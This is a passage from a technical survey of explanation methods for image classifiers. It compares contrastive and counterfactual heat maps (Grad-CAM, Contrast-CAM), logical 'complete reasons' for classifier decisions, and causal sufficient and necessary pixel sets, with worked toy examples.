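The contrastive map therefore compares Q's signed map with the average of all the signed maps, weighted by class probability. The $N$ signed maps and the $N$ class probabilities are enough to produce every heat map the three methods would give for that image.

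The formula fits two findings about the dog-and-cat photograph. When Q equals P, it becomes $\sum_j P_j (H_j - H_P)$, which is positive where the image supports the rival classes more than P. It should therefore highlight the cat, as the published map does. When Q is a golf ball, its signed map may be weak everywhere in the photograph, leaving roughly the average map, which is close to $H_P$ for a confident network. This would explain why most of the 999 contrastive maps resemble the Grad-CAM map.

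For VGG-16 on ImageNet, the full explanation consists of 1,000 signed maps of 14 by 14 cells each, or 196,000 scores. This is more than the roughly 150,000 numbers in the input image, which has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each.

### Two birds and a cat

Suppose a network that classifies images as either spoonbill or flamingo is given an image of a spoonbill standing beside a cat. It predicts "spoonbill", P, with probability 0.9, and Q is "flamingo". We divide the image into three regions to keep the example small.

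| Map | Body | Neck | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed map for spoonbill, $H_P$ | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Signed map for flamingo, $H_Q$ | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Counterfactual-CAM | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Contrast-CAM | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |

With two classes, the contrastive formula reduces to $P_P (H_P - H_Q)$. The difference between the signed maps is (0, 2, −1). Multiplying by 0.9 gives (0, 1.8, −0.9), and the cut-off turns this into (0, 1.8, 0), the result the ornithologist wanted. The body has the highest score in the Grad-CAM map but scores zero in the contrastive map because it supports both birds equally.

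With more than two classes, Contrast-CAM no longer isolates the contrast between P and Q. Suppose we add a class "tiger cat" with the signed map (−1, −1, 6), and the probabilities are 0.6 for spoonbill, 0.2 for flamingo and 0.2 for tiger cat. The probability-weighted average of the three signed maps is (1.4, 0.2, 0.6). Subtracting the flamingo map gives (−0.6, 1.2, 0.6), so the contrastive map now highlights the cat as well as the neck. The cat appears because it supports the third class. It lowers the spoonbill logit and doesn't affect the flamingo logit, so it can't explain why spoonbill beat flamingo.

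This may be why the published map for "Why bullmastiff, rather than boxer?" highlights the cat, which supports classes such as tiger cat. The signed maps for those classes enter the average in proportion to their probabilities. The cross-entropy loss does not single out P, so for the same photograph, "Why bullmastiff, rather than boxer?" and "Why tiger cat, rather than boxer?" have the same contrastive map, which is better described as answering "Why not boxer?"

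To compare only P and Q, we can backpropagate $S_P - S_Q$ instead of the loss. This gives the map $[H_P - H_Q]^+$, which is (0, 2, 0) in the example regardless of the score the network gives tiger cats.

### What if the bird were absent?

The counterfactual map in the example marks the cat. AlRegib and Prabhushankar take this to mean that the network would base its decision on the cat if the bird were missing. But if the network has the same final stage as ResNet-18, we can calculate what would actually happen without the bird.

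In the two-class version, a probability of 0.9 means the spoonbill logit leads the flamingo logit by the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. The body contributes nothing to this lead and the neck contributes 2. If we set both regions' activations to zero, the lead falls to 0.2 and the probability to 0.55. The network therefore still outputs "spoonbill" when only the cat is left, even though the cat counts against that label. If we remove the cat instead, the lead grows to 3.2 and the probability to 0.96, as Selvaraju and colleagues' reading predicts.

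Another network could have the same signed maps but different constants, so that it gives "spoonbill" a probability of only 0.6. "Spoonbill" then leads by 0.4, and removing the bird turns this lead into a deficit of 1.6, so the label changes to "flamingo". The network's Grad-CAM and counterfactual maps are the same as before, and its contrastive map is (0, 1.2, 0). Researchers usually rescale heat maps before displaying them, after which each of the three maps looks the same for both networks.

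So a reader can answer "What if the bird were absent?" from the signed maps and the probabilities, but not from the three pictures. This holds for a network of this kind, provided that "absent" means setting activations to zero in the last convolutional layer. Removing the bird from the photograph would have different effects, because each cell's activation depends on a wide patch of pixels. The edit would also change cells over the cat, and whatever replaced the bird would produce its own activations. The maps also don't help with "What if the dog had feathers?", which adds patterns that are not in the image.

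### Faults, road signs and image quality

The published evidence for these methods consists mostly of examples. In the earlier seismic example, the Grad-CAM map covers an area that a viewer could mistake for a salt dome, another of the four classes, while the map for "Why fault, rather than salt dome?" covers only the fault. Prabhushankar and colleagues had already found a similar result on a different set of seismic images. A subtraction that removes the support common to both classes should have this effect, so the example is good evidence that the contrastive map can be more specific.

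The map is weaker evidence about the counterfactual question. AlRegib and Prabhushankar conclude from the highlighted horizons that the network would have chosen "horizons" if there had been no fault. But the map is evidence only that the horizons lower the fault logit. Without the fault, the network might have chosen any of the other three classes. They say that interventions on such data are impossible. This is true of the rock itself, but a researcher could paint unbroken layers over the fault in the image and run the network again.

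Another example comes from a network that recognizes 14 kinds of traffic sign. The map explaining why it labelled a sign as forbidding a turn rather than as a stop sign highlights the bottom-left corner. A person would more naturally mention the missing letters S-T-O-P. AlRegib and Prabhushankar explain the corner by the training data, in which only the stop sign has a straight edge there, so a missing edge is enough to rule it out. This is a plausible and useful discovery about a shortcut, and they say that a correlation map did not reveal it. However, the map shows only the location, and the researchers inferred from their knowledge of the signs that the network checks for a straight edge.

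The same paper's survey of explanation methods lists only people looking at the maps as a way of evaluating Counterfactual-CAM and Contrast-CAM. It also says that no metrics had been designed for counterfactual or contrastive explanations.

Prabhushankar and colleagues also tried Contrast-CAM on a network that rates image quality from 0 to 1. The network gave a compressed photograph of a lighthouse a score of 0.58. The map for "Why 0.58, rather than 0.75?" highlights the lighthouse, and the map for "Why 0.58, rather than 1?" also highlights the cliff and parts of the sky. The loss is the squared error, $(f - Q)^2$, where $f$ is the network's score and $Q$ is the score it is contrasted with. Its gradient is $2(f - Q)$ times the gradient of $f$, so changing $Q$ can change only the map's strength and sign. But the network rates the picture in patches. If the sky patches score about 0.8, their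 sign flips between $Q = 0.75$ and $Q = 1$, which could make the sky appear only in the second map. In that case, the two maps show which patches score above or below $Q$, which is useful but doesn't require a new kind of explanation.

The only numerical results that AlRegib and Prabhushankar report are the gains on CIFAR-10C and Office described earlier, which came from feeding contrastive gradients to a second network. These gains did not depend on anyone understanding a heat map, so they do not support the claim that three maps make an explanation complete.

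### Later contrastive maps

In 2022, Wang and Wang proposed explaining why a network chose one class over the others by backpropagating the class's probability instead of its logit. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated most of their experiments. In our notation, the resulting signed map for class $t$ is proportional to

$$H_t - \sum_{s \neq t} w_s H_s, \qquad w_s = \frac{P_s}{1 - P_t}$$

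The weights $w_s$ add up to 1, so Wang and Wang's method subtracts a weighted average of the rival classes' maps. Setting $t = Q$ and reversing the sign gives Contrast-CAM's map for Q, up to the positive factor $1 - P_Q$. Contrast-CAM therefore shows exactly the regions that Wang and Wang's method marks as negative for Q, so evidence about either method is also evidence about the other.

Eriksson and colleagues first tested small changes to ImageNet photographs on nine networks. They nudged each pixel by up to 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that a given explanation recommended for the target class. Following the ordinary gradient raised the class's logit, while following the weighted contrastive gradient raised its probability and the network's accuracy. Subtracting only the strongest rival's gradient had the same effect as the weighted version, but subtracting the plain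 average over all the other classes did not, because averaging over so many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes dilutes the few serious rivals. These results confirm that explaining a logit is a different task from explaining a decision.

Eriksson and colleagues could not reproduce the look of the original heat maps. In every example they show, the ordinary Grad-CAM map without its cut-off had a larger negative area than positive area, whereas Wang and Wang reported the opposite. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that the maps were drawn differently, but the original paper does not describe the drawing method in detail. This matters to anyone who reads an answer off the coloured areas, because a display choice can change which regions seem to count against a class.

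Other researchers subtract one class's map from another's directly. *Contrastive Optimization* (2024) does this with HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that multiplies each activation by its own gradient rather than by an average gradient. Its maps are designed to recover the difference between two logits and show where in the image it arises. Such a map matches "Why P rather than Q?" more closely than the cross-entropy version does, because no third class affects it. *Counterfactual-Based Saliency mAP* also covers questions about two images, such as why one is P while the other is Q. Lipton's Difference Condition works best for these questions because they compare two actual cases.

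### Disagreement between the maps

The uncertainty map in *VOICE* is the pixel-by-pixel variance of the contrastive maps for the plausible classes. In the formula, the average $\sum_j P_j H_j$ is the same for all of these maps, so it doesn't affect the variance. If we don't cut off negative values, the uncertainty map is therefore the variance of the signed maps $H_Q$. It shows where these maps differ, and P has no special role in it.

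Prabhushankar and AlRegib tested the method on 500 random ImageNet photographs, with six networks and four explanation methods. For each photograph, they measured how much the explanation and its uncertainty map overlapped by dividing the area that both highlight by the area that at least one highlights. With Grad-CAM on VGG-16, the overlap averaged 0.39 when the label was correct and 0.52 when it was wrong. The overlap was also greater for wrong labels with every other pairing of an explanation method and one of the five convolutional networks.

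On the sixth network, a Swin Transformer, two of the four explanation methods gave the opposite result. Prabhushankar and AlRegib attribute this to the network's coarse 7 by 7 grid, which they had to stretch over the whole photograph. For one method, Grad-CAM++, the reversal disappears when they raise the threshold for counting a pixel as highlighted from 0.1 to 0.4. Their explanation doesn't cover the other method, guided backpropagation, because it works at the level of pixels and doesn't use that grid.

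A large overlap is therefore a reasonable warning that a label may be wrong, at least for convolutional networks. But the variance merges the contrasts into one picture, so an ornithologist who sees uncertainty at the neck can't tell whether it comes from the contrast with a flamingo or with a heron.

### Small changes and large ones

A gradient describes the effect of a small change, but the question "What if the dog were absent?" is about a large one. In the OR classifier, gradients can miss the effect of a large change entirely. Suppose each cue has an activation of 1 when present, the "yes" logit is the smaller of 1 and the sum of the two activations, and the "no" logit is fixed at 0.5. With both cues present, the sum is 2 and the "yes" logit is 1. Weakening either cue slightly leaves both logits unchanged, so every gradient is zero and all three heat maps are blank. Yet removing both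 cues changes the decision to "no".

Small changes can also mislead in the opposite way. Elliott (2021), in *Explaining Classifiers Using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, points out that the smallest edit that stops a network from labelling a photograph "bird" is in practice spread across the image, and works by breaking the classifier rather than by altering the bird. Even a correct account of what such an edit would do may therefore reveal little about the things in the picture. Penalizing edits that disturb the network's middle layers gives changes that do follow the object.

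Defenders of these maps can reply that the maps are hypotheses to check. AlRegib and Prabhushankar describe explanations this way, and *Introspective Learning* says that abductive reasoning creates a hypothesis and then tests its validity. On this view, a map only has to help someone choose which of the enormous number of possible edits to try, even if it is wrong about large changes.

Eriksson and colleagues' second experiment is a check of this kind. They used a VGG-16 trained on 200 bird species and selected photographs in which the runner-up species had a probability above 0.1. On average, the top species had 71% of the two species' combined probability. The researchers then blurred everything except the regions that the weighted map marks as negative for the runner-up. These are the regions Contrast-CAM would highlight for "Why the top species rather than the runner-up?" The top species'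 share rose to 80%. When they instead kept the regions that ordinary Grad-CAM marks as negative for the runner-up, the top species' share fell to 60%. Replacing the other regions with black or an average colour gave similar results.

These are large edits, and the contrastive map predicted the direction of their effect better than the ordinary map did. This is good evidence that gradients carry some information about large changes. However, the experiment measures only an average shift between two species. It doesn't answer the what-if question of what the network would decide about a particular photograph, including whether it would choose a third species.

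To find that out, someone has to make the edit and run the network, so the answer comes from the new output rather than the map. Each check takes only one forward pass. For the traffic sign, a researcher could draw a straight edge across the bottom-left corner and see whether the logit for "stop" rises.

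## The complete reason: one logical formula for why and what-if questions

With a heat map, we have to run the network again to answer each what-if question. If we can write a classifier as a logical formula, we can work out the results of many such runs in advance. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) uses this idea to define the complete reason for a decision, a single formula that answers "Why P?" and many what-if questions about a given input.

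### Greg's admission

One of Darwiche and Hirth's examples is a college that admits applicants who pass the entrance exam and also meet at least one of three other conditions. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", its rule is

$$\text{exam} \wedge (\text{applied before} \vee \text{good grades} \vee \text{work experience})$$

Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are poor. The college admits him. He has two sufficient reasons, "exam and applied before" and "exam and work experience". The complete reason joins all the sufficient reasons with "or", which simplifies to

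$$\text{exam} \wedge (\text{applied before} \vee \text{work experience})$$

The complete reason leaves out good grades because Greg doesn't have them, and it can only use features of the input it explains. Without this restriction, the college's whole rule would count as the reason for every admission.

Darwiche and Hirth call the complete reason a necessary and sufficient condition for explaining the decision. It is sufficient because the college admits anyone who meets it. It is necessary only in the sense that any looser condition would either fail to guarantee admission or mention something that isn't true of Greg, such as good grades. Applicants can still be admitted without meeting it. Susan passed the exam and has good grades, but she is a first-time applicant without work experience. She doesn't meet Greg's complete reason, and the college admits her anyway. Darwiche and Ji proved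 that applicants meet the complete reason exactly when the features they share with Greg are enough for admission.

### Implicants and implicates

Two terms from logic describe how to get reasons from the formula. An implicant is a list of features that together guarantee that a formula is true. It is prime if dropping any feature removes that guarantee. An implicate is a list of features, at least one of which must be present whenever the formula is true. It is prime if this doesn't hold for any shorter version of the list.

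Darwiche and Hirth proved that the prime implicants of the complete reason are the sufficient reasons for the decision. Darwiche and Ji proved that its prime implicates are the necessary reasons. The 2020 paper had used "necessary reason" differently, to mean the only sufficient reason for a decision. Greg's necessary reasons are {exam} and {applied before, work experience}. The college would have rejected him if he had failed the exam, or if he had neither applied before nor gained work experience.

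For the two toy classifiers with both cues present, the complete reason is the same as the classifier's own formula:

| Classifier | Complete reason for "yes" | Sufficient reasons | Necessary reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | A ∧ B | {A, B} | {A}, {B} |
| OR | A ∨ B | {A}, {B} | {A, B} |

To answer "What if cue B were absent?", we set B to false. A ∧ B becomes false, and since {B} is a necessary reason, the AND classifier switches to "no". A ∨ B stays true, so the OR classifier still says "yes", and we must remove both cues to change its decision. The logical formula gives the right answer for every edit, even though the gradient maps for this decision could be blank, as we saw.

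The formula can also answer questions about combinations of features. Another college in Darwiche and Hirth's paper admits applicants with good grades who have passed the exam, are male or come from a rich hometown. Bob has good grades, failed the exam, is male and comes from a rich hometown, so the complete reason for his admission is

$$\text{good grades} \wedge (\text{male} \vee \text{rich hometown})$$

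The college would still have admitted Bob if he had been a woman from the same town, or a man from a poor town, but not if he had been a woman from a poor town. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features, here sex and hometown, could alter it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when each of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature, as both of the sufficient reasons for admitting Bob do.

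### Deriving one set of reasons from the other

Darwiche and Ji's main example is a larger admissions classifier. It rejects an applicant who scored below 1450 on the SAT, has a medium grade point average (GPA), and failed both the essay and the interview. The decision has three necessary reasons: {interview}, {SAT, essay} and {GPA, essay}. Each name stands for the applicant's actual result, so the complete reason is

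$$\text{interview} \wedge (\text{SAT} \vee \text{essay}) \wedge (\text{GPA} \vee \text{essay})$$

The sufficient reasons are the minimal sets that share at least one feature with every necessary reason. Each must contain the interview, because {interview} has no other member. To share a feature with the other two necessary reasons, we can add either the essay, which belongs to both, or both SAT and GPA. This gives {interview, essay} and {interview, SAT, GPA}, the two sufficient reasons that Darwiche and Ji list. Conversely, the minimal sets that share a feature with both sufficient reasons are the three necessary reasons.

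Darwiche and Ji credit this duality to Ignatiev and colleagues, who established it in 2020. To see why it holds, suppose we fix some features, none of which belong to a certain necessary reason. Then every feature in that necessary reason can change, and some change to them alters the decision, so the fixed features are not sufficient. Conversely, if the fixed features are not sufficient, some change to the other features alters the decision. The changed features must then include a whole necessary reason, which shares no features with the fixed set.

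A complete list of answers to "Why P?" therefore determines a complete list of the smallest sets of features that could change P, and vice versa. The lists have to be complete because if we know only that {interview, essay} is sufficient, we can't tell that changing the interview result alone would change the decision.

### What-if questions the formula leaves open

The complete reason is not enough to answer every what-if question. In another of Darwiche and Hirth's examples, a classifier outputs "yes" if feature Z is present and X and Y are either both present or both absent. When all three are present, the complete reason is X ∧ Y ∧ Z. Removing any one of them changes the decision to "no", but removing X and Y together leaves it at "yes", for a different reason. A classifier that requires all three features has the same complete reason for the same input, but it outputs "no" when X and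 Y are both removed.

The complete reason therefore gives two guarantees. If the edited input still satisfies it, the decision stays the same. If each feature has only two possible values, reversing all the features in one necessary reason and nothing else changes the decision. For other edits, we have to check the classifier itself.

Features with more than two values weaken the second guarantee. In the admissions example, GPA can be low, medium or high. If the applicant had passed the essay, the classifier would have accepted them with a high GPA but still rejected them with a low one. The necessary reason {GPA, essay} identifies which features to change but not which values to give them. This is a serious gap for images, since a pixel in one colour channel usually has 255 other values.

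Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, fixed this by letting reasons mention sets of values. In their example, a classifier decides that an overweight patient over 55 with blood type A is susceptible to a disease. One necessary reason is {weight, blood type}, but only some of the six ways to change both features change the decision. The patient would not be judged susceptible with normal weight and type O, but would be if underweight with type AB. The improved reason is "overweight, or blood type A, B or AB". A patient can fail this condition only by having type O and being either underweight or of normal weight, and both cases change the decision.

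The improvement also helps answer "Why P?" In Darwiche (2023), *Logic for Explainable AI*, a decision tree returns yes for a person aged 42 with a body mass index of 28. The original complete reason only repeats the intervals containing these numbers, an age of at least 40 and an index from 27 up to 30. The improved one is "an age of at least 18 and an index of at least 27, or an age of at least 40 and an index of at least 25", which is much closer to how the tree works.

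### A formula for each rival class

A contrastive question needs a different formula. The earlier toy classifier separates foxes, flamingos and spoonbills by body colour and neck shape. Its complete reason for labelling a bird "spoonbill" is "pink and no S-shaped neck". The colour and the neck are each a necessary reason, but the formula does not include which change leads to which other label. If we swapped the labels "fox" and "flamingo", the complete reason for "spoonbill" would stay the same, but the answer to "Why spoonbill rather than flamingo?" would change from the neck to the colour.

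Darwiche and Ji answer the question with the complete reason for the decision "not flamingo", which for the spoonbill is "no S-shaped neck". For "not fox", the complete reason is "pink". Darwiche illustrates the method with a lender that can approve a large loan, approve a small loan or decline the application. Suppose an applicant gets a small loan and wants to know why it wasn't a large one. We merge "small loan" and "declined" into a single class and compute the complete reason for the merged decision. Its necessary reasons are minimal sets of features that, suitably changed, lead to a large loan.

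Joining these two formulas with "and" gives back the complete reason for "spoonbill". This is no accident. Every input belongs to exactly one class, so being a spoonbill is the same as being neither a flamingo nor a fox. Darwiche and Ji also prove that we can extract the complete reason from each part of an "and" statement separately. With $R_P$ for the complete reason for P, it follows that

$$R_P = \bigwedge_{Q \neq P} R_{\text{not } Q}$$

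where the large symbol joins the formulas for all the rivals with "and". For an ImageNet classifier, the 999 contrastive formulas together determine the answer to "Why P?", but the label swap shows that we can't recover them from that answer. All of these formulas concern the label, so an edit counts only if the network actually outputs Q.

Geibinger and colleagues treat the contrastive question as a separate problem whose answer must contain a reason for P and a matching reason for Q. They found that "matching" can mean two things. In their example, a bird is a pelican if it has a pouch under its beak. It is a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. The bird being classified is large and has a pouch, a white body and webbed feet, but no grey wing. The smallest change that would make it a seagull is to remove the pouch and shrink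 the bird. The shortest pair of reasons, however, is "pouch" for pelican and "no pouch, small, grey wing" for seagull. This second answer includes a grey wing, which this bird would not need because it already has a white body and webbed feet. Someone who asks "Why pelican rather than seagull?" could reasonably want either answer, so fully specifying P and Q does not settle which one to give.

### Turning a network into a formula

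Darwiche and Hirth can compute a complete reason quickly once the classifier is in a suitable form, a circuit that branches on one feature at a time. Take a classifier that outputs "yes" if Z and X are present, or if Z is absent and Y is present. The input has all three features. The first step adds, at each branching, the case in which both branches hold. Here that case is "X and Y", which guarantees a "yes" whether or not Z is present. The second step deletes everything that requires a value the input doesn't have, which removes the branch for an absent Z. What remains is

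$$(Z \wedge X) \vee (X \wedge Y)$$

which is the complete reason. Both steps take time proportional to the size of the circuit.

The circuit itself can be huge. Darwiche and Ji tested their methods on circuits that Shih, Choi and Darwiche had derived from probabilistic classifiers. The largest had about 3.7 million nodes for only 46 yes-or-no features.

Neural networks are harder to convert. Darwiche describes a method for networks whose inputs and unit outputs are all 0 or 1. Each unit is then a small logical function, and combining these functions gives a formula for the whole network. This has worked for networks with hundreds of inputs, but VGG-16 has about 150,000, and its units output continuous values. These results are far from giving a complete reason for its decision on the dog and the cat.

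A short complete reason can also have too many readings to list. Suppose it consists of 20 pairs of features and requires at least one from each pair:

$$(A_1 \vee B_1) \wedge (A_2 \vee B_2) \wedge \dots \wedge (A_{20} \vee B_{20})$$

There are 20 necessary reasons, one for each pair. A sufficient reason contains one feature from every pair, so there are $2^{20}$ of them, or more than a million.

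Darwiche and Ji ran into this problem with a decision tree that recognizes handwritten digits with 88% accuracy. They tried to list every sufficient reason for each of 1,000 decisions, and 622 of the attempts exceeded their one-minute limit. The other decisions had over 1,800 sufficient reasons on average. Each decision had only about 100 necessary reasons, which took an average of a hundredth of a second to list. They prove that a decision never has more necessary reasons than the tree has endpoints with a different label. Listing only the shortest sufficient reasons also helped, since there were about five or six per decision and only one attempt timed out. But the shortest sufficient reasons aren't enough to work out all the necessary ones, because the duality needs the full list.

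### Checking a single reason

If we give up on the complete reason, we might still look for one sufficient or necessary reason directly. Showing that certain pixels guarantee a decision is the harder task, because we have to rule out a different decision on every possible image that contains them. One altered image is enough to show that changing certain pixels can alter a decision.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* recounts results that Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020. For neural networks, finding the smallest necessary reason is NP-hard, so no known method avoids running times that can grow explosively with the size of the problem. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is in a class of problems that computer scientists believe is harder still. For decision trees, the smallest necessary reason is easy to find, but finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard. Geibinger and colleagues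 place their basic contrastive problem, which compares two given cases, in the same class as finding the smallest sufficient reason for a neural network. These are worst-case results, so a particular network may be easier, but no method can be both exact and fast for every network unless common beliefs about computation are wrong.

Even a correct answer may be of little use if the features are pixels. Darwiche shows a 16-by-16-pixel image of a handwritten zero that a small convolutional network classified correctly. Three white pixels are a sufficient reason for the decision. The other 253 can be black or white in any combination, about $10^{76}$ images in all, and the network will classify every one as a zero. A heat map could not have established this. But it is a strange answer to "Why zero?", because almost all of those images are noise that nobody would show to the network, and the three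 pixels have no meaning by themselves.

### Probabilities instead of guarantees

The usual remedy is to require only that the decision hold with high probability. *Unifying Formal Explanations* puts sufficient and contrastive reasons into one framework of this kind, where "contrastive" again means that the decision changes to anything other than P. Both kinds of reason become the smallest set of features $S$ for which some value $v(S)$ reaches a threshold $\delta$. For sufficient reasons, the value is the probability of the same decision when we fix the features in $S$ and draw the rest from a stated distribution. For contrastive reasons, we fix everything outside $S$ and take the probability of a different decision. If $\bar{S}$ stands for the features outside $S$, the two definitions imply

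$$v_{\text{con}}(S) = 1 - v_{\text{suff}}(\bar{S})$$

So if we know one value for every set of features, we know the other. For the toy classifiers, with both cues present in the input and all four inputs equally likely, the values are as follows:

| Set $S$ | AND, sufficient | AND, contrastive | OR, sufficient | OR, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cues | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| A alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
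| B alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |

The smallest sets with a sufficient value of 1 are the exact sufficient reasons, and the smallest sets with a contrastive value above 0 are the exact necessary reasons. *Unifying Formal Explanations* claims that setting $\delta$ to 1 recovers both exact definitions, but the table shows that this is wrong for contrastive reasons, whose values never reach 1 here. An exact necessary reason needs only one change to its features that alters the prediction, while a probability of 1 requires practically every change to those features to alter it.

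Probabilities also bring a new difficulty, because fixing more features can make the decision less certain. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" unless cue A is present without cue B, and the input has both. The probability of "yes" is 0.75 with nothing fixed, but falls to 0.5 if we fix A. So we can't always find a minimal set by starting with all the features and dropping them one at a time. The search can stop at a set that contains a smaller one that works. *Unifying Formal Explanations* proves that finding a minimal set for one decision is NP-hard for neural networks, even when the distribution is just a finite dataset.

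Its more encouraging results concern global reasons, which average the value over all inputs instead of explaining one decision. Fixing more features never lowers this average, so dropping features one at a time does find a minimal set. With a finite data set, this search takes polynomial time for any model that is fast to run, including a neural network. If the features are also independent, a similar search that adds features one at a time finds a contrastive set whose size is within a known factor of the smallest possible.

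This is an advance for data such as loan applications, where "income" means the same thing in every row. It helps much less with photographs, because a global reason is a fixed set of pixel positions, and the dog may be on the left in one picture and on the right in the next. The data set is also finite, so a handful of exact pixel colours will often match only one photograph in it. Those pixels then count as perfectly sufficient only because there is no other matching photograph to check. And a global reason, by design, doesn't answer "Why bullmastiff?" about one photograph. Other researchers explain single images instead and accept approximate sets of pixels or regions.

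### Concepts in place of pixels

Canizales and colleagues keep the logical definitions but apply them to concepts such as "harbour" and "forest". They use CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to find the directions that represent these concepts inside an image network. For "harbour", they run captions about harbours through CLIP's text encoder and average the outputs to get a direction. A linear map fitted to training images then translates between CLIP's internal space and that of the network they want to explain. To erase a concept, they remove the component along its direction from the network's representation of an image, then run the remaining layers.

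A sufficient reason is now a minimal set of concepts that preserves the label whichever of the other concepts we erase. With a vocabulary of 20 concepts, confirming exactly that a single concept is sufficient would take $2^{19}$ runs, or about 524,000. Canizales and colleagues reduce this to one run by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the label away from the original one. Under this assumption, if the label stays the same when we erase all the other concepts at once, it also stays the same when we erase only some of them.

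They report evidence for this assumption, but it could fail. In the photograph of the dog and the cat, suppose "short fur" alone gives the label "bullmastiff", restoring "cat" changes the label to "tiger cat", and then restoring "heavy jowls" changes it back. Short fur would count as sufficient based on the single run, even though erasing only the jowls from the full photograph changes the label to "tiger cat".

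Canizales and colleagues tested the approach on CLIP itself, ResNet18 and VGG19, using everyday images and satellite photographs. One of their three algorithms uses the duality to search for both kinds of reason together. A few short explanations covered a large majority of the images that shared a label, and also applied to images not used in the search. In their examples, "harbour" alone is enough for the label "ship" and "forest" alone for "deer", while changing the label requires erasing two concepts. These networks are of realistic size, far too large for researchers to convert into formulas, and "harbour" is a much more useful answer than three white pixels. It also suggests that the network may recognize ships partly by their surroundings.

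The drawback is that this changes the question, since erasing the harbour direction halfway through a network is different from removing the harbour from the photograph. In practice, the erasure can also alter the strength of neighbouring concepts. The answers also depend on the chosen vocabulary, because a cue that nobody listed can't appear in any reason. The definitions still don't include a contrasting label Q. Darwiche's merging method suggests how to add one, by looking for erasures that produce the label "deer" specifically. The shortcut would then need to assume that restoring a concept never turns some other label into "deer".

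Summaries over many images also lose the duality. Canizales and colleagues combine the reasons for individual images into a chart of the most common ones. For "ship", their examples include {harbour} as a sufficient reason and {bay, countryside} as a contrastive one. If keeping the harbour guarantees the label, erasing the bay and the countryside can't change it, so these reasons must come from different images unless the assumption about restoring concepts fails. The chart shows which concepts often matter for the label "ship", but working out what would change a particular image's label requires the full list of reasons for that image.

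## Image regions that are both sufficient and necessary

The logical definitions become usable on large image networks if each pixel is either shown or masked and we test a set of pixels by running the network. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Causal Identification of Sufficient, Contrastive and Complete Feature Sets in Image Classification*, look for a set of pixels that produces the network's label when shown alone and changes that label when masked. They call the set complete if no smaller part of it does both.

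We use the terms from the 2026 revision of their paper. In the first version, they called these sets "contrastive", although the definition doesn't include an alternative class Q. They used "complete" only for larger sets that also restore the network's original confidence.

### Pixels as switches

Chockler and Halpern laid the groundwork in *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024), which treats a classifier as a two-layer structural causal model in which the pixels are the causes, the label is the effect, and no pixel influences another. Masking a pixel means setting it to a baseline value, which is 0 in Kelly and Chockler's experiments.

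Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, treat pixels as independent. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph of a ladybug are related, but they argue that this relation is only a correlation, because putting a coloured patch over part of the photograph leaves the other pixels unchanged. The argument is convincing for questions about the label, since the network accepts any combination of pixel values, but it doesn't extend to questions about the world the photograph depicts.

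The two-layer model also simplifies Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause. Their clause about holding other variables at their actual values has no effect, because masking some pixels doesn't change the others. An actual cause of the label "ladybug" is therefore a minimal set of pixels whose masking changes the label.

### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

Let $N$ be the network's label for an image $x$. For a set of pixels $S$, let $x_S$ be the image with only $S$ shown, and $x_{-S}$ the image with only $S$ masked. The two tests are

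$$N(x_S) = N(x) \quad \text{(sufficient)}, \qquad N(x_{-S}) \neq N(x) \quad \text{(necessary)}$$

A sufficient set is a minimal set that passes the first test, a necessary set is a minimal set that passes the second, and a complete set is a minimal set that passes both. For the two toy classifiers, with both cues present and masking treated as absence, the sets are as follows:

| Classifier | Sufficient sets | Necessary sets | Complete set |
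|---|---|---|---|
| AND | {A, B} | {A}, {B} | {A, B} |
| OR | {A}, {B} | {A, B} | {A, B} |

The complete set is the same for both classifiers. On its own, it shows what happens when both cues disappear, but not what happens when only one does.

Sufficiency is also a weaker property here than it was for logical formulas, because the test masks all other pixels with a single background. Kelly and Chockler show a set of pixels that is sufficient for "ladybug" but that the network labels "newt" when a few more pixels are added. Their paper gives the number of added pixels as 10 in a figure and 20 in the text, both tiny fractions of the image's 50,176 pixels.

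A made-up photograph with three regions shows what can follow from this:

| Regions shown | Label |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | ladybug |
| A and B | ladybug |
| B and C | ladybug |
| A and C | newt |
| A | ladybug |
| B, C or nothing | something else |

Region A is sufficient. Region B is necessary, because masking it leaves A and C, which the network labels "newt". A and B have no pixels in common, although a logical sufficient reason always shares a feature with every necessary one. The set {A, B} is complete.

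Kelly and Chockler also define a stronger kind of sufficient set, which must keep the label however we mask the remaining pixels. In the example, {A, B} and {B, C} are strongly sufficient. Every strongly sufficient set contains an ordinary sufficient set, meaning one that is sufficient against the single background. One of their lemmas states the reverse, that every strongly sufficient set lies inside an ordinary one, but the only ordinary sufficient sets in the example are {A} and {B, C}, and neither contains {A, B}.

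### Confidence and what remains

A set of pixels can be enough to keep the same label, but with much less confidence. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, ResNet50, a convolutional network, labels a photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. From the sufficient set alone, it gives the same label with a confidence of 0.04, which can still be the highest of 1,000 classes.

They therefore add a threshold, $\delta$, between 0 and 1. The pixels must restore the label with at least $\delta$ times the original confidence, so with $\delta = 0.5$ the washbasin set would need a confidence of at least 0.3. A 1-complete set must match the original confidence exactly, in practice to four decimal places. Adjustment pixels are the pixels we have to add to a complete set to make it 1-complete.

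Adjustment pixels can lower the confidence as well as raise it. The washbasin's complete set scored about 0.76, higher than the whole photograph's score, so the adjustment pixels had to bring it down to 0.6. ResNet50 also labels the adjustment pixels alone "washbasin". The final set covered 82% of the image.

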